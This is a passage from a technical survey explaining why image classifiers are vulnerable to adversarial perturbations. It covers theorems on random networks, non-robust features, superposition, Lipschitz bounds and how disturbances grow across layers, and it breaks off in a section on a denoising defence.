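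The formula is often inaccurate on trained networks. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports that it makes the boundary seem much too close, except for images within 0.01 of the boundary. Moving along the gradient until the label changed gave a far better estimate, so the gradient was more reliable as a direction than as a measure of distance. Under gradient masking, the formula can instead overestimate the distance, giving a large ratio even if an adversarial example is nearby.

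*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) rejects Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation. A ReLU network is linear within regions where no unit switches on or off. The paper found that the clean image and its FGSM version lay in different regions, and that the path between them crossed more regions than a path in a random direction. This rules out exact linearity but not approximate linearity, since a line with many slight bends can still be nearly straight.

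### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any weakness must come from its structure. For a linear score with d inputs and random weights w, the typical score for an image x is ‖w‖ · ‖x‖ / √d, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given image when d is large. The gradient is w, so dividing the score by ‖w‖ gives the distance to the boundary, which is about ‖x‖ / √d. For a 224×224 color photograph, that is about 0.26% of ‖x‖.

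*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures, the L1 norm of the gradient before training grows with √d, where d is the number of inputs, however the layers are arranged. Goodfellow and colleagues' sum grows faster, with n, because it keeps the size of each weight fixed, while standard starting weights get smaller as the number of inputs rises.

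Several theorems then confirmed that such networks have adversarial examples near their inputs. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Shacham, 2020) proved this for fully connected ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. The distance was again ‖x‖ / √d, up to logarithmic factors, and following the gradient in tiny steps was enough to find the example. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) showed that one step is enough for two-layer networks.

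*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) replaced the narrowing condition with a much milder one. It also addressed the argument about linear regions by showing that, although the gradient of a ReLU network can change abruptly, a random ReLU network is still close to linear over a fairly large ball around the input. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the conditions on width altogether.

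All these networks were fully connected, but *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extended the result to convolutional ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers. The proof applies the same rotation to the list of channel values at every position of the input. Random filters are equally likely to point in any direction, so rotated inputs are as likely as the original to get either label. In high dimensions, any set that contains a fair share of the rotated inputs lies close to almost all the others, so an input with the opposite label must be nearby. The proof does not provide a way to find that input, and its distance bound depends heavily on the number of channels at each position, which is only three in a colour photograph.

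### One gradient step on a random convolutional network

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, closed much of this gap. Their network has several convolutional layers and a final weighted sum, and the sign of its single output H is the label. They prove that with a probability of at least 95% over the random weights, one gradient step flips the sign. If most input values are not close to zero, the step's length is at most a constant times ‖x‖ / √d, where d now counts all the input values. For random weights, no attack can flip the sign with a substantially smaller change.

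The proof rests on three lemmas. Each holds with high probability, for constants a and C that do not grow with the size of the image:

- Bounded output: |H(x)| ≤ a.
- Large gradient: ‖∇H(x)‖ ≥ C.
- Stable gradient: at every point within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient differs from ∇H(x) by at most C/3.

Suppose H(x) is positive. The last two lemmas show that the gradient's length is at least 2C/3 throughout that neighbourhood. Following the gradient downhill for a distance of 2a/C therefore lowers the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. The output started no higher than a, so it ends at −a/3 or lower, which changes the label. The full proof reaches the same value with a single straight step. The distance 2a/C does not depend on the size of the image, but the length of the image vector grows with √d, so the step becomes a smaller fraction of that length as d increases.

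The output stays bounded because standard random weights keep the typical activation below a constant, and the terms of the final sum mostly cancel. The gradient stays large because each layer shortens a given vector by no more than a constant factor.

Stability is the hardest part to prove. As the number of positions grows, the output depends less on any single hidden unit, so it changes little when some units change their slope as the input moves. The proof also needs a limit on each layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. To get this limit, Daniely and Mehalel split the activations into spatial frequencies. A convolution acts on each frequency separately, so the split breaks one enormous matrix into many small ones that ordinary random-matrix theory can handle.

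The theorem is narrower than the paper's title. It requires random weights and a fixed number of layers. The number of channels can at most double from one layer to the next, and it must exceed a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions. The activation function must be smooth, which excludes ReLU but allows smooth versions of it. Daniely and Mehalel expect similar ideas to work for ReLU. Their network also has no pooling, batch normalisation or skip connections.

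The constants are also very loose. Even with one convolutional layer, the proof guarantees only that a step of about 15,000 is long enough, while a 224×224 photograph with values between 0 and 1 has a length of at most 388. So the theorem shows how the distance shrinks as images grow, but gives no useful figure for images of ordinary size.

No layer in this network amplifies a disturbance by more than a constant factor, and the number of layers is fixed, so gains that multiply with depth do not explain why the label flips. A random linear score has the same weakness with no hidden layers. Gains from layer to layer can still make a network more vulnerable.

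### Why training leaves the weakness in place

Training moves a network far from its random initial weights. It raises the margins and could in principle remove the sensitivity to small changes. Ilyas and colleagues argue that ordinary training does not discourage this sensitivity, because faint patterns in real images help predict the label.

A pattern can be both useful and fragile. Suppose every pixel is brighter than average by 0.002 in photographs of dogs and darker by 0.002 in photographs of cats, with independent random noise of 0.1 on top. A single pixel is almost useless for telling the two apart. But averaging 150,528 pixels reduces the noise to 0.00026, so the average separates dogs from cats almost without error. An attacker can reverse the result by shifting every pixel 1/255, or about 0.004, toward the other class.

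Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With y = +1 for one class and −1 for the other, they call it useful if

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

and robustly useful if it still predicts the label after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted change to each image:

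average of min_δ [ y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A feature that is useful but fails the second test is a non-robust feature. The average brightness in the invented example is one.

To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues took a training image, such as one of a cat, and attacked it until an ordinary network classified it as another class they had picked, such as "dog". They then stored the image with the label "dog". To a person, the labels in the resulting set would look wrong. The researchers trained a new network on this set and tested it on normal images with correct labels. In one version they picked the new class at random, and in the other they gave every class a fixed replacement, so that, for example, all cat images were labelled "dog". Their second image collection was a reduced form of ImageNet.

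| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| attacked images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| attacked images, fixed replacement labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The test with fixed replacements is harder, because a network that learned the visible shapes would label every normal cat a dog and score close to zero. The new networks must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in normal images. This helps explain why adversarial examples transfer, since networks trained on the same images are likely to learn the same faint patterns.

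### Objections to non-robust features

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a genuine feature ought to be useful for more than supervised classification. They trained networks on image sets containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, using four methods. Three of these need no labels; one, for example, trains the network to fill in hidden parts of an image. They then measured how well a linear classifier could read the classes from what each network had learned. On CIFAR-10, the robust features kept at least 79.1% of the accuracy that the original images gave under every training method, while the non-robust features kept only 30.7% under the worst method.

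Some researchers conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training. This limits what "feature" can mean here, but the explanation of the attacks still largely holds, because the attacked networks are supervised classifiers and the shortcuts work for them.

Another objection is that some adversarial examples may have nothing to do with patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and mention that Preetum Nakkiran had built examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how common such "adversarial bugs" are. They trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights. An adversarial example that also changes the average output of those four probably uses a pattern from the data, while one that hardly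 changes it exploits a quirk of the attacked network.

They scored each successful example from 0, for no change in the four networks, to about 1, for a change as large as that between two normal images of the classes concerned. On a ResNet-50 trained normally on CIFAR-10, the share of examples below 0.1 fell quickly as the budget grew:

| Budget | Share of successful examples scoring below 0.1 |
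|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, nearly all successful attacks used patterns that other networks also respond to, while most of those at 1/255 did not. However, networks of the same design may share a quirk, which this method would wrongly count as a pattern in the data.

Crawford and colleagues tested both kinds of example under the random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts they had used in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while examples made specifically not to transfer went back to the correct label in 85.7% of cases.

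Crawford and colleagues also repeated the relabelling experiment, and got 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with fixed replacements. With examples made not to transfer, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, about the level of guessing. They therefore reproduced both Ilyas and colleagues' finding and Nakkiran's exception.

Ilyas and colleagues' claim about "robust" training data held up less well. They had changed images until they produced the same activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network as the original images did. Ordinary training on the changed images gave a network some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the network's accuracy under attack was 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training gave 61.6%. The network had still learned fragile features from the changed images, and most of the successful attacks on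 it at 8/255 used patterns shared with other networks.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest why robust and non-robust features are so hard to separate. A non-robust feature may respond to a small part of something meaningful, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to a meaningless pattern in the dataset.

### Too many features in too few dimensions

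A newer explanation is that a network stores features in overlapping directions, an arrangement researchers call superposition. ResNet-18 represents each ImageNet photograph with 512 numbers before it computes the logits of 1,000 classes. It cannot give every class a direction perpendicular to all the others, so activating one feature partly activates others. Normal images activate few features at once, which keeps this interference small, but an attacker can activate many features together so that their weak interference adds up.

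Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on an artificial task. Each input value counts as evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence, so they could recompute the correct answer after every attack. When the network had fewer dimensions than classes, PGD found adversarial examples, and its perturbations closely matched the directions predicted from the interference, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97. PGD found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts at each perturbation budget when the network had one dimension per class.

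Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another instead of sliding filters across it. On CIFAR-10, they compressed the representation just before the logits to between 2 and 10 dimensions. They compared each attack's effect on the classes it didn't target with the effect predicted from interference between the class directions. The correlation was 0.89 with 2 dimensions but only 0.16 with 10, one for each class. Attacks still succeeded at 10 dimensions, so interference in the last layer explains little about them. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

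Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the bolder claim that superposition may be the main cause. In small artificial networks, they found that vulnerability increased with superposition, apart from one dip, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They had no way to change the amount of superposition in a real network, so in ResNet-18 they could test only whether adversarial training reduces it, and only indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations using a few active features at a time, and found that the approximations were more accurate for adversarially trained ResNet-18s. Less superposition would produce that result, but so would a network that had stopped using many fragile features, as Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts.

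## When does a disturbance grow as it passes from layer to layer?

The explanations so far mostly treat a network as one function from pixels to logits. Inside the network, each layer can enlarge, shrink or remove the disturbance it receives, depending on the layer's weights, the image and the direction of the disturbance.

Write h_l for the output of layer l on the clean image and d_l for the disturbance there, so that d_0 is the perturbation δ. A layer with weight matrix W_l computes

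h_l = φ(W_l h_(l−1) + b_l)

where φ is an activation function such as ReLU. A convolution fits this form too. Its matrix is enormous, but it repeats the same few filter weights. On the attacked image, the layer receives h_(l−1) + d_(l−1) instead. If the disturbance is small, each unit's output moves by the slope of φ times the change in its input:

d_l ≈ D_l W_l d_(l−1)

D_l is a diagonal matrix of slopes, which for ReLU are 1 for active units and 0 for inactive ones. The product J_l = D_l W_l is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. Applying the rule at every layer in turn gives

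d_l ≈ J_l J_(l−1) … J_1 δ

Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, derive this formula and build attacks from it. They note that the formula can fail when the Jacobian maps the perturbation to zero, because only the omitted terms matter in that case.

No layer can stretch a vector by more than the spectral norm of its Jacobian, written ‖J‖, so the disturbance obeys

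‖d_l‖ ≤ ‖J_l‖ · ‖J_(l−1)‖ · … · ‖J_1‖ · ‖δ‖

up to the error of the approximation. The slope of a ReLU never exceeds 1, so ‖W_k‖ can replace each ‖J_k‖. The inequality then holds exactly, for every image and every size of perturbation. The smallest number that works as such a limit for a whole network is its Lipschitz constant. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for two layers, so no efficient method is known. The product of spectral norms is easy to compute, but it is only a ceiling. A disturbance can stay far below it or shrink.

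### Two directions through the same two layers

This example uses a network with two numbers per layer and no activation function. The first layer, diag(2, 0.5), doubles the first number and halves the second. The second layer is diag(3, 0.5). The clean signal is (0.1, 1), and the attacker can add 0.01 to either number. The percentages are the relative disturbance E_l, the length of the disturbance divided by the length of the clean signal at the same layer.

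| Position | Clean signal | Length of signal | Disturbance on first axis | Disturbance on second axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| input | (0.1, 1) | 1.005 | 0.01 (1.0%) | 0.01 (1.0%) |
| after layer 1 | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.539 | 0.02 (3.7%) | 0.005 (0.9%) |
| after layer 2 | (0.6, 0.25) | 0.650 | 0.06 (9.2%) | 0.0025 (0.4%) |

On the first axis, the disturbance becomes six times as long, but its relative size grows about ninefold, because the signal loses a third of its length on the way. In general,

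E_l / E_(l−1) = (‖d_l‖ / ‖d_(l−1)‖) ÷ (‖h_l‖ / ‖h_(l−1)‖)

so the relative disturbance grows at a layer exactly when the layer stretches the disturbance more than it stretches the signal. A disturbance that doubles while the signal triples has grown in absolute terms and shrunk in relative ones.

Random noise has no preferred direction, and in a wide layer this matters a great deal. Suppose the two layers had 1,000 axes, with a combined gain of 6 on one axis and 0.25 on the other 999. Noise spreads evenly over all of them, so its length typically changes by a factor of

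√((6² + 999 × 0.25²) / 1000) ≈ 0.31

An attack that starts at the same length as the noise but points along the one sensitive axis still grows sixfold and ends up 19 times as long as the noise.

If the second layer is diag(0.5, 3) instead, the spectral norms are still 2 and 3, so the bound is still 6. But the two layers together act as diag(1, 1.5), so no disturbance can grow by more than a factor of 1.5. This is because the second layer shrinks the direction that the first stretches most. The signal ends at (0.1, 1.5). A disturbance on the first axis falls from 1.0% to 0.7% of the signal's length, and one on the second axis stays at 1.0% even though it grows by a factor of 1.5.

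Scaman and Virmaux applied this observation to real networks, where the product bound is exact only if each layer's most stretched direction, after the activation step, lines up exactly with the direction that the next layer stretches most. ReLU only switches units off, so it can do little to align the two. For two random directions in a very wide layer, even the most favourable pattern of active units leaves an overlap of just 1/π, or about 0.32. The true gain of five layers with four activation steps between them would then be about π⁴ ≈ 97 times smaller than the bound. This assumes that each layer has one direction with a far larger gain than any other, which trained layers may not have. Scaman and Virmaux therefore treat this factor as the best improvement one can hope for.

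### ReLU, pooling, normalisation and skip connections

In *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, Avant and Morgansen (2021) worked out the gain when a disturbance is large enough to switch a ReLU on or off. If a unit's input rises from −1 to 1, its output rises from 0 to 1, so half of the change gets through. If the input falls from 1 to −3, the output falls from 1 to 0, so a quarter of the change gets through.

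ReLU can still raise the relative disturbance, because it also removes part of the signal. Suppose it removes half of the signal's squared length, leaving 71% of its length. A disturbance confined to active units keeps its full length, so its relative size rises by 41%. If the disturbance is instead spread evenly over active and inactive units, it shrinks by the same factor as the signal, and its relative size doesn't change.

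Max pooling has a gain of at most 1 when its windows do not overlap, as with the 2×2 windows in VGG. Scaman and Virmaux give this limit for max pooling in general, but Avant and Morgansen show that it is wrong for overlapping windows. If 3×3 windows move two pixels at a time, one value can be the maximum in four windows. A change to that value then appears four times in the output, which doubles the length of the disturbance, so the gain can reach 2. The ImageNet ResNets have one such pooling layer near the input.

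How much average pooling shrinks a disturbance depends on the disturbance's pattern across the map. When a ResNet averages a final 7×7 map, a disturbance that raises all 49 values equally shrinks to a seventh of its length, while one whose rises and falls cancel disappears. The clean map has no negative values after a ReLU, so its values don't cancel. It still shrinks to a seventh of its length or less, so averaging never lowers the relative size of a uniform disturbance.

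The gain of batch normalisation is its learned multiplier divided by the feature map's standard deviation, so a multiplier of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 give a gain of 10. The scale of the preceding filter doesn't affect the combined gain of the two steps, because doubling the filter's weights also doubles the standard deviation, which halves the gain of the normalisation. A convolution's spectral norm is therefore not informative by itself in a network with batch normalisation, and one has to compute the gain of the two steps together.

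Subtracting the mean can also make a disturbance larger relative to the signal without changing the disturbance's length. Suppose the values in a map average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and an attack adds 0.1 to each, or 1% of the signal. Subtracting the mean of 10 leaves a signal of typical size 1 and a disturbance of 0.1, so the relative disturbance rises to 10%.

With a skip connection, y = F(x) + x, the Jacobian of the block is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of F. Scaman and Virmaux's general algorithm adds the bounds of branches that meet in this way, so the gain is at most 1 + ‖J_F‖. A ResNet-50 has 16 such blocks. If F has a spectral norm of 0.5 in each, and we ignore the ReLU after each addition, the bound for all 16 is 1.5¹⁶, or about 657. The disturbance can grow this much only if F's contribution points in the same direction as the existing disturbance in every block.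 If the contribution were always perpendicular to the disturbance, as unrelated directions nearly are in a wide layer, each block would multiply the disturbance's length by at most √1.25, and all 16 together by at most about 6. F's contribution can also point against the disturbance and shrink it.

### Why fine patterns and smooth patterns have different gains

For a convolution, the directions with high and low gain are easiest to describe as patterns of fine or coarse detail. Take a single row of pixels and the filter (−1, 2, −1), which doubles each value and subtracts its two neighbours. On a constant row the output is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 times the input. On a row that alternates between +1 and −1, the output at each +1 is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. For a wave that advances by an angle ω from one pixel to the next, the gain is

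2 − 2 cos ω

which rises from 0 for a constant row to 4 for the alternating one, the highest frequency that pixels can represent. A wave that repeats every four pixels has a gain of 2.

Photographs consist mostly of smooth variation, so a filter like this can weaken the signal while it strengthens an attack. Suppose the row has an average brightness of 0.5 and a gentle wave of height 0.1 that repeats every 12 pixels. An attacker adds an alternating pattern of ±0.01. The filter removes the constant part and shrinks the wave to a height of 0.027, but enlarges the attack to ±0.04. In root-mean-square size, the disturbance grows from about 2% of the signal to more than twice the signal. Other filters in the same layer would usually preserve more of the picture, so this ratio would rise less for the layer as a whole.

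The smoothing filter (¼, ½, ¼) has the opposite preference, with a gain of ½ + ½ cos ω, which is 1 on a constant row and 0 on an alternating one. If one filter follows the other with no ReLU in between, their gains multiply at each frequency:

(2 − 2 cos ω)(½ + ½ cos ω) = sin² ω

The result is at most 1, although the product of the two spectral norms is 4. The second version of the two-layer example has the same mismatch.

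A real layer has many channels, so each frequency has a small matrix, with one row per output channel and one column per input channel, instead of a single gain. Each matrix stretches its input by certain factors along perpendicular principal directions. These factors are the layer's singular values, and the largest one over all frequencies is the layer's spectral norm. Random filters do not block any frequency the way (−1, 2, −1) does. In the random layers that Daniely and Mehalel studied, the singular values very probably have a positive lower limit as well as the upper limit that their proof needs.

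The calculation by frequency is exact only if the filter wraps around from one edge of the image to the other, but most networks surround the image with zeros. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) gives a bound that holds for any treatment of the edges and any image size. A common alternative is the power method, which starts with a random pattern and repeatedly applies the convolution and its transpose until the most stretched pattern dominates. Scaman and Virmaux run it on any such layer f without writing out the matrix, by taking the gradient of ½‖f(x) − f(0)‖². If the power method stops early, it underestimates the norm, so its result cannot serve as a guaranteed upper bound. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with a fast method that approaches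 the norm from above.

### From AlexNet's bounds to measured gains

The best-known bounds come from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the paper that first attacked deep image classifiers. For AlexNet, the eight-layer network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, the paper lists bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. Their product limits a disturbance's growth to a factor of about 793,000. The paper assumes that max pooling cannot lengthen a disturbance, but AlexNet has three pooling layers with overlapping 3×3 windows. By Avant and Morgansen's result, the guaranteed limit should therefore be eight times higher, at about 6.3 million.

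The bound of 6.3 million is too large to give a useful guarantee. The smallest change that makes two logits equal moves each by half the margin, so the label cannot change as long as the change in the logits is shorter than the margin divided by √2. For a margin of 2, the bound therefore guarantees the label only against perturbations shorter than 0.0000002, while changing a single colour value by 1/255 gives a perturbation of length 0.004. A small bound would rule out adversarial examples, but Szegedy and colleagues warned that large bounds do not prove that they exist.

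Later work compared such products with gains that real inputs produce. Scaman and Virmaux trained convolutional networks of increasing depth on MNIST and searched for the input with the largest gain. Their improved bound takes account of how well neighbouring layers align:

| Layers | Product bound | Improved bound | Largest gain found | Product ÷ gain found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 174 | 86 | 25.5 | 7 |
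| 5 | 790 | 335 | 22.2 | 36 |
| 7 | 12,141 | 3,629 | 43.6 | 278 |
| 10 | 4,500,000 | 820,000 | 107.8 | about 42,000 |

The search probably missed the true maximum. Scaman and Virmaux also tested a ten-layer network with only two inputs, where they could check a fine grid of points. The grid gave a gain of 17.1, while the search gave only 5.8. An error of that size would barely narrow the gap in the last row. For one trained AlexNet, their product bound was 36 million and their improved bound was 5.5 million.

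*Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports smaller gaps between the bound and the largest measured gain for two small networks. The bound was 998 and the largest measured gain was 27.9 for one network, and they were 727 and 19.3 for the other.

Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much AlexNet's five convolutional layers together can amplify a tiny perturbation of each of 500 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they deleted the rows and columns of the layers' matrices that belong to inactive ReLUs and to values that max pooling discards, then multiplied the remaining matrices. The largest singular value of the product is the exact maximum amplification for that photograph. The highest value across the 500 photographs was 1.44. The product of the layers' separate bounds was 2,510, over 1,700 times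 as large.

They also took a million pairs of ImageNet photographs and, for each pair, divided the distance between the outputs by the distance between the inputs. The largest ratio was 0.0073, about 1/200 of 1.44. Two ordinary photographs are far apart and rarely differ along the direction to which the network is most sensitive, which varies from image to image. ReLU also shrinks the distance. Removing the ReLUs raised the largest ratio to 0.091 for AlexNet, and from 0.048 to 1,100 for GoogLeNet, a deeper network.

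The local gain of 1.44 holds only for very small perturbations. Zou and colleagues moved 50 photographs along their most sensitive directions until the label changed, which took perturbations with L2 lengths of around 1,000 on the 0-to-255 scale, or about 4 on the 0-to-1 scale. At that distance, the ratio of output change to input change was far below the local gain. Each photograph's most sensitive direction still worked better than most of the 1,000 random directions they tried for it.

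The gap is largest in deep networks. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) reports that the product bound for a ResNet-50 was about 40 orders of magnitude above the largest Jacobian norm computed over 200,000 ImageNet pictures. Even before training, the bound was around 10²⁷.

The highest gain measured on sample images may be lower than the highest gain over all inputs, so Khromov and Singh searched for inputs with higher gains. They took the 1,000 pictures with the highest gains in a ResNet-18 and blended them into a million new inputs. The gains shifted upward, but by less than a factor of 2. In a small two-dimensional problem, where they could sample the whole input space, the true maximum was about 144, compared with 136 at the training points and a product bound of 389. The ResNet-18 test makes a gain near the product bound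 implausible, but it does not rule out higher gains at inputs that an attacker picks, because blended photographs are not adversarial examples.

Training also changes the measured gain, even when the architecture stays the same. Khromov and Singh found that training a fully connected network with 256 units per hidden layer raised its largest gain on the training data 63-fold.

Avant and Morgansen narrowed the gap by lowering the upper bound, which they compute separately for each image and perturbation budget. They find the ReLUs that no perturbation within the budget can switch on, and drop those units from the matrices before computing the norms. This raised the guaranteed safe distance from 0.0005 to 0.052 on one MNIST digit, and from 0.0004 to 0.004 on one CIFAR-10 picture. With larger budgets, more units can switch on, and the bound rises towards the one that covers all images.

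### Do disturbances in early layers grow the most?

Many papers assume that a disturbance in the layers nearest the pixels grows most because it has more layers to cross. *DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) derives the product of Jacobians and its upper bound, and concludes from them that perturbations "are progressively amplified through the network". In *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning*, Li (2026) adds disturbances to a hidden layer during training, and allows only smaller ones in layers further from the output, reasoning that the network will amplify them more.

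Both arguments start from an upper bound, which cannot show that anything grows. To see what the claim needs, follow one disturbance and write g_k for the factor by which layer k changes its length. Between layer l and the output, layer L, the disturbance changes by

g_(l+1) · g_(l+2) · … · g_L

Starting one layer earlier multiplies this product by g_l, which makes the total larger only if g_l is above 1 for that particular disturbance. Ten further layers with a gain of 1.2 each would multiply the size of a disturbance by about six, while ten with a gain of 0.8 each would reduce it to about a ninth.

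Even when every layer has a spectral norm above 1, the largest possible growth can be smaller for a disturbance that enters earlier. In the second version of the two-layer example, the layers are diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 3). A disturbance that enters between them can grow by a factor of up to 3, while one that enters at the input crosses both layers and can grow by a factor of at most 1.5. The product bound gives the opposite order, with 3 for the later entry and 6 for the earlier one. With the original second layer, diag(3, 0.5), the largest gains are 3 and 6, so the common claim that earlier disturbances can grow more is correct.

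Zou and colleagues' figures allow a partial check on a real network. Their bound for AlexNet's first convolutional layer is 0.26, so that layer shortens every disturbance to about a quarter of its length or less. Yet the five convolutional layers together had a gain of 1.44 on the most sensitive photograph, so the later layers, including pooling, must have lengthened that disturbance at least 5.5 times. The claim holds in this case, though 5.5 is far below the factor of about 9,600 that the later layers' bounds would allow. For the least sensitive photographs, with total gains near 0.2, the same calculation doesn't show that the later layers amplified anything.

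The first layer's bound is only 0.26 largely because this AlexNet takes pixel values from 0 to 255. For inputs between 0 and 1, the same network would need first-layer weights 255 times as large, which would raise the bound to 67 without changing any label. An absolute gain in the first layer therefore means little unless the pixel scale is known, but the relative disturbance is the same on either scale as long as zero still stands for black.

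Li compares disturbances of equal length in different layers, which raises a similar difficulty. A length of 0.01 may be large relative to the activations of one layer and negligible relative to those of another. An attacker who can change only pixels also cannot choose the length at a hidden layer, because the earlier layers determine it.

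## How large is the disturbance at each layer of real networks?

Products of spectral norms only give an upper bound on how much a disturbance can grow. To measure the actual growth, researchers pass a clean image and its attacked version through the same network and subtract the outputs at every layer. The raw differences are hard to compare across layers, because layers differ in how many values they hold and how large those values are. Research groups have corrected for this in different ways, and their choice has affected their results.

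### Running the measurement

The tester picks images that the network classifies correctly, attacks them, and records the outputs for the clean and attacked versions at the same points in the network. The weights stay fixed, and batch normalisation has to use the means and standard deviations stored during training. If it computed new ones for each batch, the clean and attacked images would pass through slightly different networks. The measured disturbance also depends on whether the recording point comes before or after a ReLU, which removes part of both the signal and the disturbance.

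A second run replaces the attack with random noise to show whether the network amplifies attacks in particular or any change to the input. The noise should be as large as the attack, and an equal L∞ limit does not guarantee that. FGSM changes nearly every value by the full ε, while noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has only about 58% of the attack's L2 norm. Randomly adding or subtracting ε for each value matches the attack in both norms.

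Random noise can fade quickly in a trained network. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, injected Gaussian noise at various layers of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, each time with 10% of the length of that layer's input. The relative size of the noise fell rapidly in the layers above. They also worked out the exact effect of one linear layer. For a matrix M with n inputs, the typical relative size of the noise changes by the factor

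(‖M‖_F / √n) ÷ (‖Mx‖ / ‖x‖)

where ‖M‖_F is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries. The first part is the layer's typical gain over all directions, and the second is its gain on the signal x. In the 1,000-axis example of the previous section, the typical gain was 0.31, so noise would drop to 31% of its relative size if the signal kept its length.

### What the usual measures can hide

As before, h is a layer's clean output and d the disturbance. Write h′ for the output on the attacked image and n for the number of values in the layer. The three common measures are

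relative disturbance: ‖d‖ / ‖h‖

per-element Euclidean distance: ‖d‖₂ / n

cosine distance: 1 − (h · h′) / (‖h‖₂ ‖h′‖₂)

Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the two outputs, so it is zero if an attack merely doubles every value.

The measures behave differently on the logits of the cat photograph. When the attack from the first section changes the logits from (4, 2, 0) to (2.5, 3, 0), the relative disturbance is 40%, the per-element distance is 0.60 and the cosine distance is 0.084. Adding 20 to every logit, both before and after the attack, doesn't change the softmax probabilities, but it reduces the relative disturbance to 5% and the cosine distance to 0.001. Multiplying every logit by 100 instead keeps those two measures at 40% and 0.084 but raises the per-element distance to 60.

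All three also fail to show whether a change is harmful. Moving the logits to (5.5, 1, 0) gives the same 40% relative disturbance but makes the "cat" classification more secure.

Per-element distance has a further quirk. If every value in a layer changes by the same amount, ‖d‖₂ grows with √n, so dividing by n makes large layers look calmer than small ones. Here is an invented network, with root-mean-square values:

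| Position | Number of values | Clean value | Change | Relative disturbance | Per-element distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| early layer | 100,000 | 1 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.00006 |
| later layer | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10% | 0.0005 |
| logits | 100 | 5 | 2.5 | 50% | 0.25 |

The relative disturbance grows fivefold at each step. The per-element distance grows eightfold and then 500-fold, so on a graph with a linear scale it would look flat until the last layer and then rise sharply.

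A single number per layer also doesn't show how the change is spread over the layer's feature maps. In *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) therefore compute the average absolute change in each map and rank the maps by it.

### A denoiser that cleaned the pixels but not the top layers

The idea that networks progressively amplify attacks owes much to a failed defence. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained a network to remove perturbations from ImageNet pictures before an Inception v3 classified them. Its training loss was the L1 distance between the pixels of the cleaned picture and those of the original. They also trained a simpler autoencoder, which squeezes the picture through a narrow layer and rebuilds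 it. The results below are for white-box attacks with a budget of 16/255, and the pixel error is on the paper's own scale:

| Input to Inception v3 | Pixel error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| clean | 0 | 76.7% |
| clean, denoised | 0.0150 | 75.3% |
| attacked | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
| attacked, denoised | 0.0164 | 13.8% |
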